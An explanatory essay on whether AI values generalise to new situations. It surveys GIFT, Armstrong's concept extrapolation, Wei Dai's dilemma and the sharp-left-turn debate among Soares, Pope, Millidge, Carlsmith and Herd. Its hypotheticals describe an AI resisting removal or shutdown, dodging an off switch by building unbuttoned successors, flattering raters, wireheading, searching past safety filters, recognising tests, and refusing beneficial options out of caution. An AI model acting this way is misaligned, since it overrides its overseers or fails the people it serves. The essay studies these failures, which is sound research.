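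A person can choose the right interpretation only if it is among the options offered. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) examined the two earlier methods and found that the interpretations they produce reflect the biases of the learning algorithm. If a neural network doesn't readily form the concept that people have in mind, both interpretations offered may be wrong.

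### Carrying a purpose over to new objects

Suppose someone shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The next week, the table has only modelling clay, a dish scrubber and a toothbrush. The scrubber looks most like a paintbrush and the toothbrush has the most similar name, but a person would pack the clay because it is useful in an art class. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) try to get robots to make the same choice.

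Their method gives a language model some demonstrations that the user prefers and some that the user doesn't, and asks what purpose explains the difference. The answer might be "pack art supplies". When the robot meets a new object, the language model decides whether the object serves that purpose. If it does, the robot treats it as the familiar object with the same role, and otherwise as a distraction. Let R be the reward function the robot learned in training, s′ a new situation, and f the translation into familiar terms, which depends on the purpose ω. The new reward is

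R(f(s′ | ω)).

De Blanc's method for ontological crises also translated new states into old ones, but it matched them by how they behave. GIFT matches them by what the user is trying to do, so two objects can match for one purpose but not for another. Clay matches a paintbrush if the user is packing art supplies, but not if the user is setting aside painting supplies.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. GIFT had to predict which of two sequences of robot movements the user would prefer. It beat the next best method by 20% on the two harder tasks and by 7% on the two easier ones.

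They warn that the language model may describe the purpose at the wrong level of abstraction, and that GIFT doesn't yet hold back when it is unsure. Both limits would matter for the parent's assistant. Suppose it has learned that family visits are good. If it describes their purpose as keeping the parent happy, the device plays the same role as a visit and earns the same reward. If it describes the purpose as keeping the parent close to the family, the device is a distraction. The assistant has to choose one of these descriptions, and can't record that nobody has settled which is right.

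### Good reasoning about a bad description

Armstrong's programme combines noticing, asking and extending in three stages: recognising relevant novelty, selecting concepts and reaching a verdict. A system that managed only the first stage could stop in time. One that also managed the second could put a clear question to a person who doesn't know the background. As it got better at the third, it should need fewer answers from people.

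Armstrong thinks language models are already good at weighing concepts but much worse at selecting them. He tested this by adapting an old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by producing a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that the fellow isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the definition and that excluding him would be wrong.

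Claude Fable 5 sided with the objector. It argued sensibly that people vary in size, colour and intelligence, and that a definition of humanity has to include all of them. It recognised the story about Plato and suggested that the first listener should have fetched a plucked bird, but it didn't consider that he might already be holding one.

This was one prompt with one model, and Armstrong admits that the prompt was misleading. Many people would also take a "fellow" to be human, though he reports no test of how many. But the example shows how sound reasoning can start from a description that omits the decisive fact. An assistant that reads in a brochure that the device is "a proven treatment for loneliness" could weigh the parent's loneliness carefully without ever checking whether the device brings anyone to visit. GIFT has a similar weakness, since its experiments supplied accurate descriptions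 of every object.

People sometimes escape such traps by becoming suspicious of the description and asking for more details. A language model can do this too if something prompts it to, so the weakness may be as much habit as ability. But the model has to become suspicious before it knows what is missing, which is difficult.

### Can caution paralyse and questions corrupt?

Wei Dai doubts that an AI system can always handle choices it can't settle by being careful. It may face many of them, and may not know how to ask a person about them without changing that person's values. A very cautious system may do nothing, or keep choosing poor options because they seem safe, while a less cautious one may corrupt the person's values despite trying hard not to.

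Noticing that its values give no clear answer doesn't corrupt anybody, but it leaves an AI with more unanswered questions if new options appear faster than people can think about them. Hedging can avoid paralysis when some option is acceptable under every candidate version of its values. For example, if a milder device gave the parent a week scored (9, 8), the assistant could choose it over the ordinary week, scored (6, 7), without settling how much contact matters. If no such option exists, worst-case planning may only keep things as they are.

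Asking the parent is riskiest when they are close to undecided. If their weight on contentment is 0.3, just below the 1/3 at which they would accept the device, a vivid description of bliss could change their answer. The assistant would then record the new answer as the parent's own view and use it to settle later cases. It can reduce this risk by asking first about smaller trade-offs that the parent already understands. It could also word the question in two opposite ways and treat conflicting replies as no answer. Neither precaution would help if every honest description of the device changed what the parent wanted.

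One researcher suggested to Dai that a system could defer to an idealised version of a person, or to people in some safe environment, rather than to people as they are. This would protect the real person from the question. But the system would have to predict the idealised person's answer, so an error in its understanding of the person could go unnoticed.

Extending values without asking avoids putting a leading question to the parent and doesn't paralyse the assistant, but it has the same drawback of removing the parent's chance to object. It is probably best to extend values where the candidates agree, hedge where a compromise sacrifices little, and ask only about choices that are both important and open. Dai's dilemma would then arise less often, but the remaining questions would be the ones most likely to change the person who answers them.

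### What counts as a safe default?

All these methods need a default for the system to follow while it is unsure. Liaw and Plaut's agent has a fallback that is always safe. The robot on the lava map can stay where it is or go back to familiar behaviour. These defaults work as long as the world stays much the same.

Suppose a hospital gave the parent the device before the assistant arrived. The assistant leaves the parent on the device if its baseline is the starting situation, as in the third row of the table of worst cases, but takes the device away if its baseline is the ordinary weeks in its training. Both policies sound cautious, and they would have led to the same advice before the device existed.

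"Do nothing" can be just as unclear. Before ventilators, doing nothing for a patient who had stopped breathing meant letting them die. Once a ventilator is running, doing nothing means the patient's heart keeps beating, perhaps for weeks, while they occupy a bed that another patient may need.

A better default is to take steps that people can undo and that leave them able to decide later. The assistant can put off buying the device for a month, because the shop will still have it. It can't safely offer a trial, since a parent who has tried the device may no longer want to stop. But delay can also do harm, as when a surgeon is waiting for a donor's organs. Plaut prefers the word "irreparable" to "irreversible", because people can adequately repair some errors that they can't reverse. Whether a repair is adequate depends on values. Missed visits can't come back, and a system that counts extra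 visits next year as adequate repair is assuming something about what visits are for.

People can choose some defaults in advance, as they do when they write instructions about their medical care. The parent could decide now, while the device is only being advertised, that the assistant must wait a month and consult the daughter before buying anything that would change what the parent wants. That rule suits the device but would be a bad one if the parent became severely depressed, because a good treatment for depression also changes what a person wants, and a month might be too long to wait.

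## Will values generalise less well than capabilities?

A rule about waiting a month and consulting the daughter protects the parent only if the assistant still cares about the rule after it becomes far more capable. Some researchers expect AI systems to carry their skills into new situations much more reliably than their values. The CoinRun agent, which dodged every obstacle and ignored the coin, is a harmless example. These researchers fear the same outcome in systems that can reshape the world, where nobody could undo the result.

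### The case for pessimism

The argument has four steps:

1. The world corrects wrong beliefs and bad plans, but it does not correct wrong values.
2. Skills from one field help in others, so almost any demanding training makes a system more capable. Only well-aimed training gives it the intended values.
3. A more capable system finds options and ideas that were absent from its training.
4. So a system that keeps improving will increasingly act in situations where its skills still work and its values may not.

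Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" against false beliefs, and this correction lets a capable model repair its own skills. One researcher imagines a model that has learned a false rule about logarithms. If it uses the rule to design a suspension bridge, the simulated bridge will fail and the model will look for the error. But if training has accidentally taught the model to make people dependent on it, no similar failure will expose the problem, and whether the model tries to change will depend on the values it already has.

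In *A central AI alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2022) compares general capability to a well that systems slide into from many directions, because the same lessons about clear thinking help with very different tasks. Becoming more capable doesn't determine what a system is trying to achieve, and no similar well pulls its goals towards human ones. Even botched training can improve capability. A developer who meant to train a model on weather records but used Spanish Wikipedia by mistake would still get a more knowledgeable model. A similar mistake in training on values might teach the wrong values.

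Steven Byrnes (2025) explains in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* how a system could move beyond its training without any outside change. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they produce ideas, keep the ones that make sense and build on them. An AI system that could do this in every field would keep creating its own distribution shift. Byrnes thought that the models available in early 2025 could not yet do this to any significant degree. AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures, but nothing can check a moral argument the way software can check every step of a mathematical proof.

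Soares warns of a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities start to work far outside its training, well enough to transform the world, but its alignment does not. He imagines a company that uses many games to train an AI to avoid wishful thinking and to let its operators remove it. After the turn, the system still avoids wishful thinking, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But it starts to resist being removed, because it could not then achieve its goal.

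The four steps imply only that wrong values will persist, but Soares also expects growing ability to break good habits. That would happen only if the system cared more about some lasting goal than about the habits. The turn also need not be sudden. Byrnes expects it to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, which might give people time to respond.

The prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares does not count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, and he admits that people who are sceptical now may remain so until it is too late. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, or perhaps seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he does not specify the thresholds.

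### What does human evolution show?

Soares's main analogy is with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who were good at passing on their genes, directly or through relatives. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness. Selection gave people hunger and sexual desire, which served fitness well enough at the time. People eventually understood fitness but did not adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms and still want good food for its own sake.

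In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that human evolution tells us almost nothing about AI. Nobody grew up in the ancestral environment and then moved to a modern city. Each brain learns from birth in its own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs than one system in two settings. Developers can also intervene when an AI learns an unwanted behaviour, whereas evolution had no way to correct a person who learned a habit that reduced their fitness.

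Pope separately attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to culture, which let people pass on what they learned. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. In most species, that learning is lost when the animal dies. Once human culture could preserve even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge grew roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution could supply it. AI developers don't throw away nearly everything their systems learn, so they can't get a comparable jump by starting to preserve it.

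Carlsmith also points out that natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. Language models, by contrast, learn what honesty and harmlessness mean in pretraining, before developers begin to shape their conduct.

Other critics deny that evolution failed, since people still want children and their descendants may one day spread through the galaxy. Byrnes replies that the answer depends on which goal we attribute to evolution. He imagines a designer called Ev who gave people their drives 100,000 years ago and has only now returned. She gave them curiosity so that they would explore their surroundings, but finds them indoors exploring video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. If they replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, she might be pleased or horrified, because we can't tell from her original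 design whether she cared about DNA or about heredity in general.

Ev is a better comparison than evolution because she chose people's drives deliberately, as developers might for an AI system. But she then left people alone for 100,000 years. The history of human drives shows that a learner can understand what its drives were for without wanting that outcome, and that inventions can let it satisfy a drive without serving the drive's purpose. This history gives little idea of how often either will happen in AI systems, which people train differently and keep watching.

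Pope suggests collecting direct evidence by checking whether particular advances in capability make particular alignment methods less effective. He lists eight methods and eleven advances, and expects few serious conflicts between them, except for methods that rely on a model's internal structure. But his advances are engineering improvements such as cheaper training. Good results would be weaker evidence about systems that refine their own training data, which Pope considers riskier.

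### The case for optimism

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues that values should carry over better than capabilities. People write about their values constantly, so a language model learns them with little extra training while learning about the world. Reward models are often just a small addition to a much larger model, which suggests that judging outcomes is simple for a system that already understands them. Judging is also usually easier than doing. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it.

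Byrnes illustrates the idea with a super-plague. He does not know how to make one, but he already knows he is against it. If an AI system's values also cover things it cannot yet do, it will recognise a terrible plan before it can carry it out.

But a super-plague is new only as technology, and using one would be wrong for familiar reasons. Other new options are easy to carry out but hard to judge morally. The player with two identical copies of a game full of sentient creatures could delete one copy with a keystroke without knowing whether that would be killing. The comparison with proofs fails here too, because we lack the kind of agreed rules for judging such cases that mathematicians have for checking proofs.

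Millidge also claims that very few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones, but slavery is a huge exception. He suggests that a system unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad. That is sensible when refusing does little harm, but it could deny a severely depressed parent a treatment that works. In 2024 Millidge contrasted a model's understanding of values with the "general struggles of AI agents", but that contrast is now dated, because agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

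### From knowing to wanting

The pessimists' claim that reality corrects wrong beliefs supports Millidge on one point. What people approve of is a fact about people, so a system that gets it wrong will make bad predictions. We should therefore expect more capable systems to understand human values better, at least where people have settled views, though a system could understand those values perfectly without sharing them.

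| What the assistant gets wrong | Example | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the world | It thinks the bliss device wears off overnight | The device is still working in the morning |
| A fact about the parent's values | It expects the parent to want the device | The parent refuses it |
| Its own goal | It wants the parent to be content, whatever the parent thinks | Only people, through training or supervision |

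Soares accepts that models can learn to answer moral questions as well as any other questions. He compares this to chimpanzees following human cues better than squirrels do. That skill would not make a cleverer chimpanzee any more likely to give up its hunger once it understood genetic fitness.

Carlsmith thinks that learning human concepts early makes a model more likely to be motivated by them, though it doesn't guarantee this. Experiments so far have had mixed results. Rewarding good conduct in a few fields improved it in many others, but OpenAI found that documents about well-behaved AI made no clear difference to how a model acted as an agent.

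Training could select against the right motives. A model that cared about doing good might stop partway through ten million calculus problems to consider whether this was the best use of its time. It would then score lower than a model that cared only about finishing. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but it would occur during training, before the model encountered anything unfamiliar.

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree mainly about how robust a system's motives will be. A firm desire to be helpful could guide a system through many new situations, as the optimists expect. The pessimists doubt that training produces a desire firm enough to survive repeated changes in the system's ideas and options.

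### How human-like do an AI's values have to be?

Carlsmith thinks that current methods may well give AI systems strange motives, but he rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that this makes disaster nearly certain. He imagines one AI system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second system is dangerous only if it meets a situation where the two concepts differ in a way that leads to serious harm. People's concepts of honesty also differ slightly, and we still trust many people in unusual situations.

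How the system uses the concept also matters. Someone sorting photographs needs only a reasonably good idea of what a cat is, but someone trying to create the most cat-like image possible will exploit every flaw in that idea. Carlsmith wants honesty to work as a filter, so that a system rejects dishonest options and chooses among the rest on other grounds. If the assistant uses its idea of manipulation only to rule out things to say, a slight error in that idea may do little damage. The same size of error is dangerous when the assistant's target is contentment, because the search for a high score leads to the device.

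However, a system that pursues a goal hard enough will search for ways past the filter, a problem known as the "nearest unblocked neighbour". Suppose the assistant's filter wrongly passes one manipulative plan in 10,000. The filter will almost certainly reject any single manipulative plan, but if the assistant considers 100,000 of them, about ten will get through on average.

Carlsmith therefore wants developers to limit a system's long-term ambitions and its opportunities to do harm, as well as giving it good filters. He suggests that they increase its abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at the new level before giving it any. If this worked, developers could shape the system's values at the level of ability it would have when acting on them, which would remove one cause of a sharp left turn. This approach would not help if the system learned a great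 deal more after the tests.

He also complains that people treat a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier. The criticism is fair, although good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Carlsmith still thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than people, and hopes that less powerful AI systems can help find an alternative.

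His approach is better suited to preventing an AI takeover than to settling unclear values. If the parent asks for the device, the assistant can buy it without being dishonest or disobedient, but the filters won't show whether it should.

### Which kinds of novelty can training cover?

Seth Herd, who worked for about two decades in a laboratory that built neural network models of the brain, wants developers to train AI systems on a much wider range of decisions. He thinks the distinction between "in distribution" and "out of distribution" is too crude for planning this training, and draws a map that shows the training data as an island. His example is a network that learns to recognise forks.

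| Forks in training | Fork in the test | Place on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five tines | A similar fork, seen from familiar angles | Near the island's edge |
| Three or five tines | Four tines | A lake, with land all around |
| Three to five tines | Six tines | A bay, open on one side |
| Three to five tines | Two tines, made of wood, seen from below through a transparent table | Far out at sea |

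Training a model as a chatbot and hoping that it will run the world well means relying on it to generalise far beyond its training. Herd proposes adding training examples of the decisions that matter most, such as whether to evade human control or what to do with an opportunity to take power. Developers would also vary details that should not affect the decision, such as the setting and the length of the task. These examples might only need to be a small share of the training, so the added cost could be modest.

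Herd's readers raised two difficulties. The first is that a language model represents text in thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows which of them matter for values. With so many dimensions, a short step in a random direction nearly always leads outside the situations covered by training, so a two-dimensional map makes the gaps look easier to fill than they are. The second is that Anthropic seems to have tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became better at recognising tests. Herd replied that this looked like really bad news for alignment.

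Herd also worries about training a system to reason about its own goals. If most of its training rewards the ruthless pursuit of power, and a little at the end teaches it that it is a helpful assistant, a strong reasoner may conclude that it was mistaken about being helpful. To avoid this, the new examples would have to be consistent with the rest of the training.

Grading novelty in this way helps developers decide where to add examples, but they still have to label those examples. It matters far more whether deleting one of two identical minds is a killing than whether a two-pronged piece of wood is really a fork.

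### Is every alignment failure a failure of value generalisation?

In 2026 Armstrong claimed that most alignment failures are failures of value generalisation. In Goodhart's law, he argues, a system takes a proxy that worked under some conditions and applies it under new ones, where the proxy has become a target. In wireheading, a system seizes control of its own reward signal because it treats the signal as the goal rather than as information about the goal. In adversarial examples, an opponent constructs a case where the measurable features usually associated with a concept no longer show whether the concept applies.

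In all three failures, something that used to indicate a value stops indicating it, so a system that could always recognise this would have some protection against each of them. But the known remedies are not interchangeable. A quantiliser limits the damage from a bad proxy by choosing less extreme options, without extending any value to new situations. ACE helped an agent identify the coin as its goal, but it would not correct random errors in a reward model's scores.

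Some failures also occur in familiar situations. A model that flatters people because its human raters rewarded flattery has learned exactly what it was trained to do. Armstrong could reply that the raters' approval was only a proxy for what they valued, and that the two differed. But "value generalisation" would then cover every difference between what training rewards and what people want, which would make the claim true almost by definition.

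*Value generalisation 2* suggests writing the known failures into the requirements for a good theory. That would be useful, but it would not explain why those failures belong together. Armstrong's test is to attempt the project and see whether it succeeds quickly or breaks down into unconnected problems. A more specific test would be to develop a method against one failure, such as wireheading, and check whether it also reduces another, such as adversarial examples, without further changes. If it did, that would show that grouping the failures under one label has some predictive value.

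### Can researchers solve alignment in parts?

Armstrong also claims that researchers cannot divide alignment into simpler problems without value generalisation. One attempt is to make a system indifferent to whether people press its off button. The system would not stop anyone from pressing the button, but it might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin, or build other systems that have no button. To respect the button's purpose, it would have to work out what that purpose requires in situations its designers never considered.

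Human oversight has the same problem. People who supervise an AI system need summaries that include everything important, and someone has to decide whether, for example, insect suffering is important. As situations become less familiar, the summaries depend more on the system's own values, which they are meant to help people check.

Armstrong concedes that limited systems can be partly safe. He has worked on several, including isolated systems that answer only narrow questions and systems that perform specific tasks with little effect on anything else. His claim is therefore about powerful, general systems. It is compatible with Carlsmith's hope that less powerful systems could do much of the remaining alignment research. If they could, partial safety would be very valuable.

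Armstrong also allows that some other method might need only a limited amount of value generalisation. But he says that if combining the two worked, the combination would be a full solution to value generalisation, because solving alignment means solving value generalisation. This makes his claim impossible to refute, since any successful alignment method would count in its favour.

One version of the claim that researchers could test is that safeguards tend to fail together in unfamiliar cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) assumes that every safety technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under some conditions, and argues that combining techniques helps only if those conditions differ enough. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. Together they will miss only 0.1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if the failures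 all have the same cause. Armstrong's argument gives a reason to expect a shared cause, since safeguards that rely on the same familiar concepts may all fail when those concepts stop fitting the world. Researchers could test several safeguards on the same unfamiliar cases and count how often they fail together.

More troublingly, Armstrong concedes that success would probably make AI systems more capable. To extend the idea of a smile to the idea of happiness, a system has to learn how smiles, hormones, brain activity and people's own reports are related, and how each can change. If someone replaced happiness with profit, the same method would help the system pursue profit in new situations. Armstrong intends to look for a version without this side effect but is not optimistic about finding one.

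He concludes that researchers should start early, while models are weaker and easier to control. He also suspects that current language models will not develop strong generalisation by themselves. If they do, the research is more urgent and adds less danger, because the abilities are coming anyway. Otherwise, the research could give AI systems the ability to act in situations unlike those in which people shaped their values. It would then reduce the danger only if developers used it to improve their systems' values as well as their skills, and a company could choose to improve only the skills.
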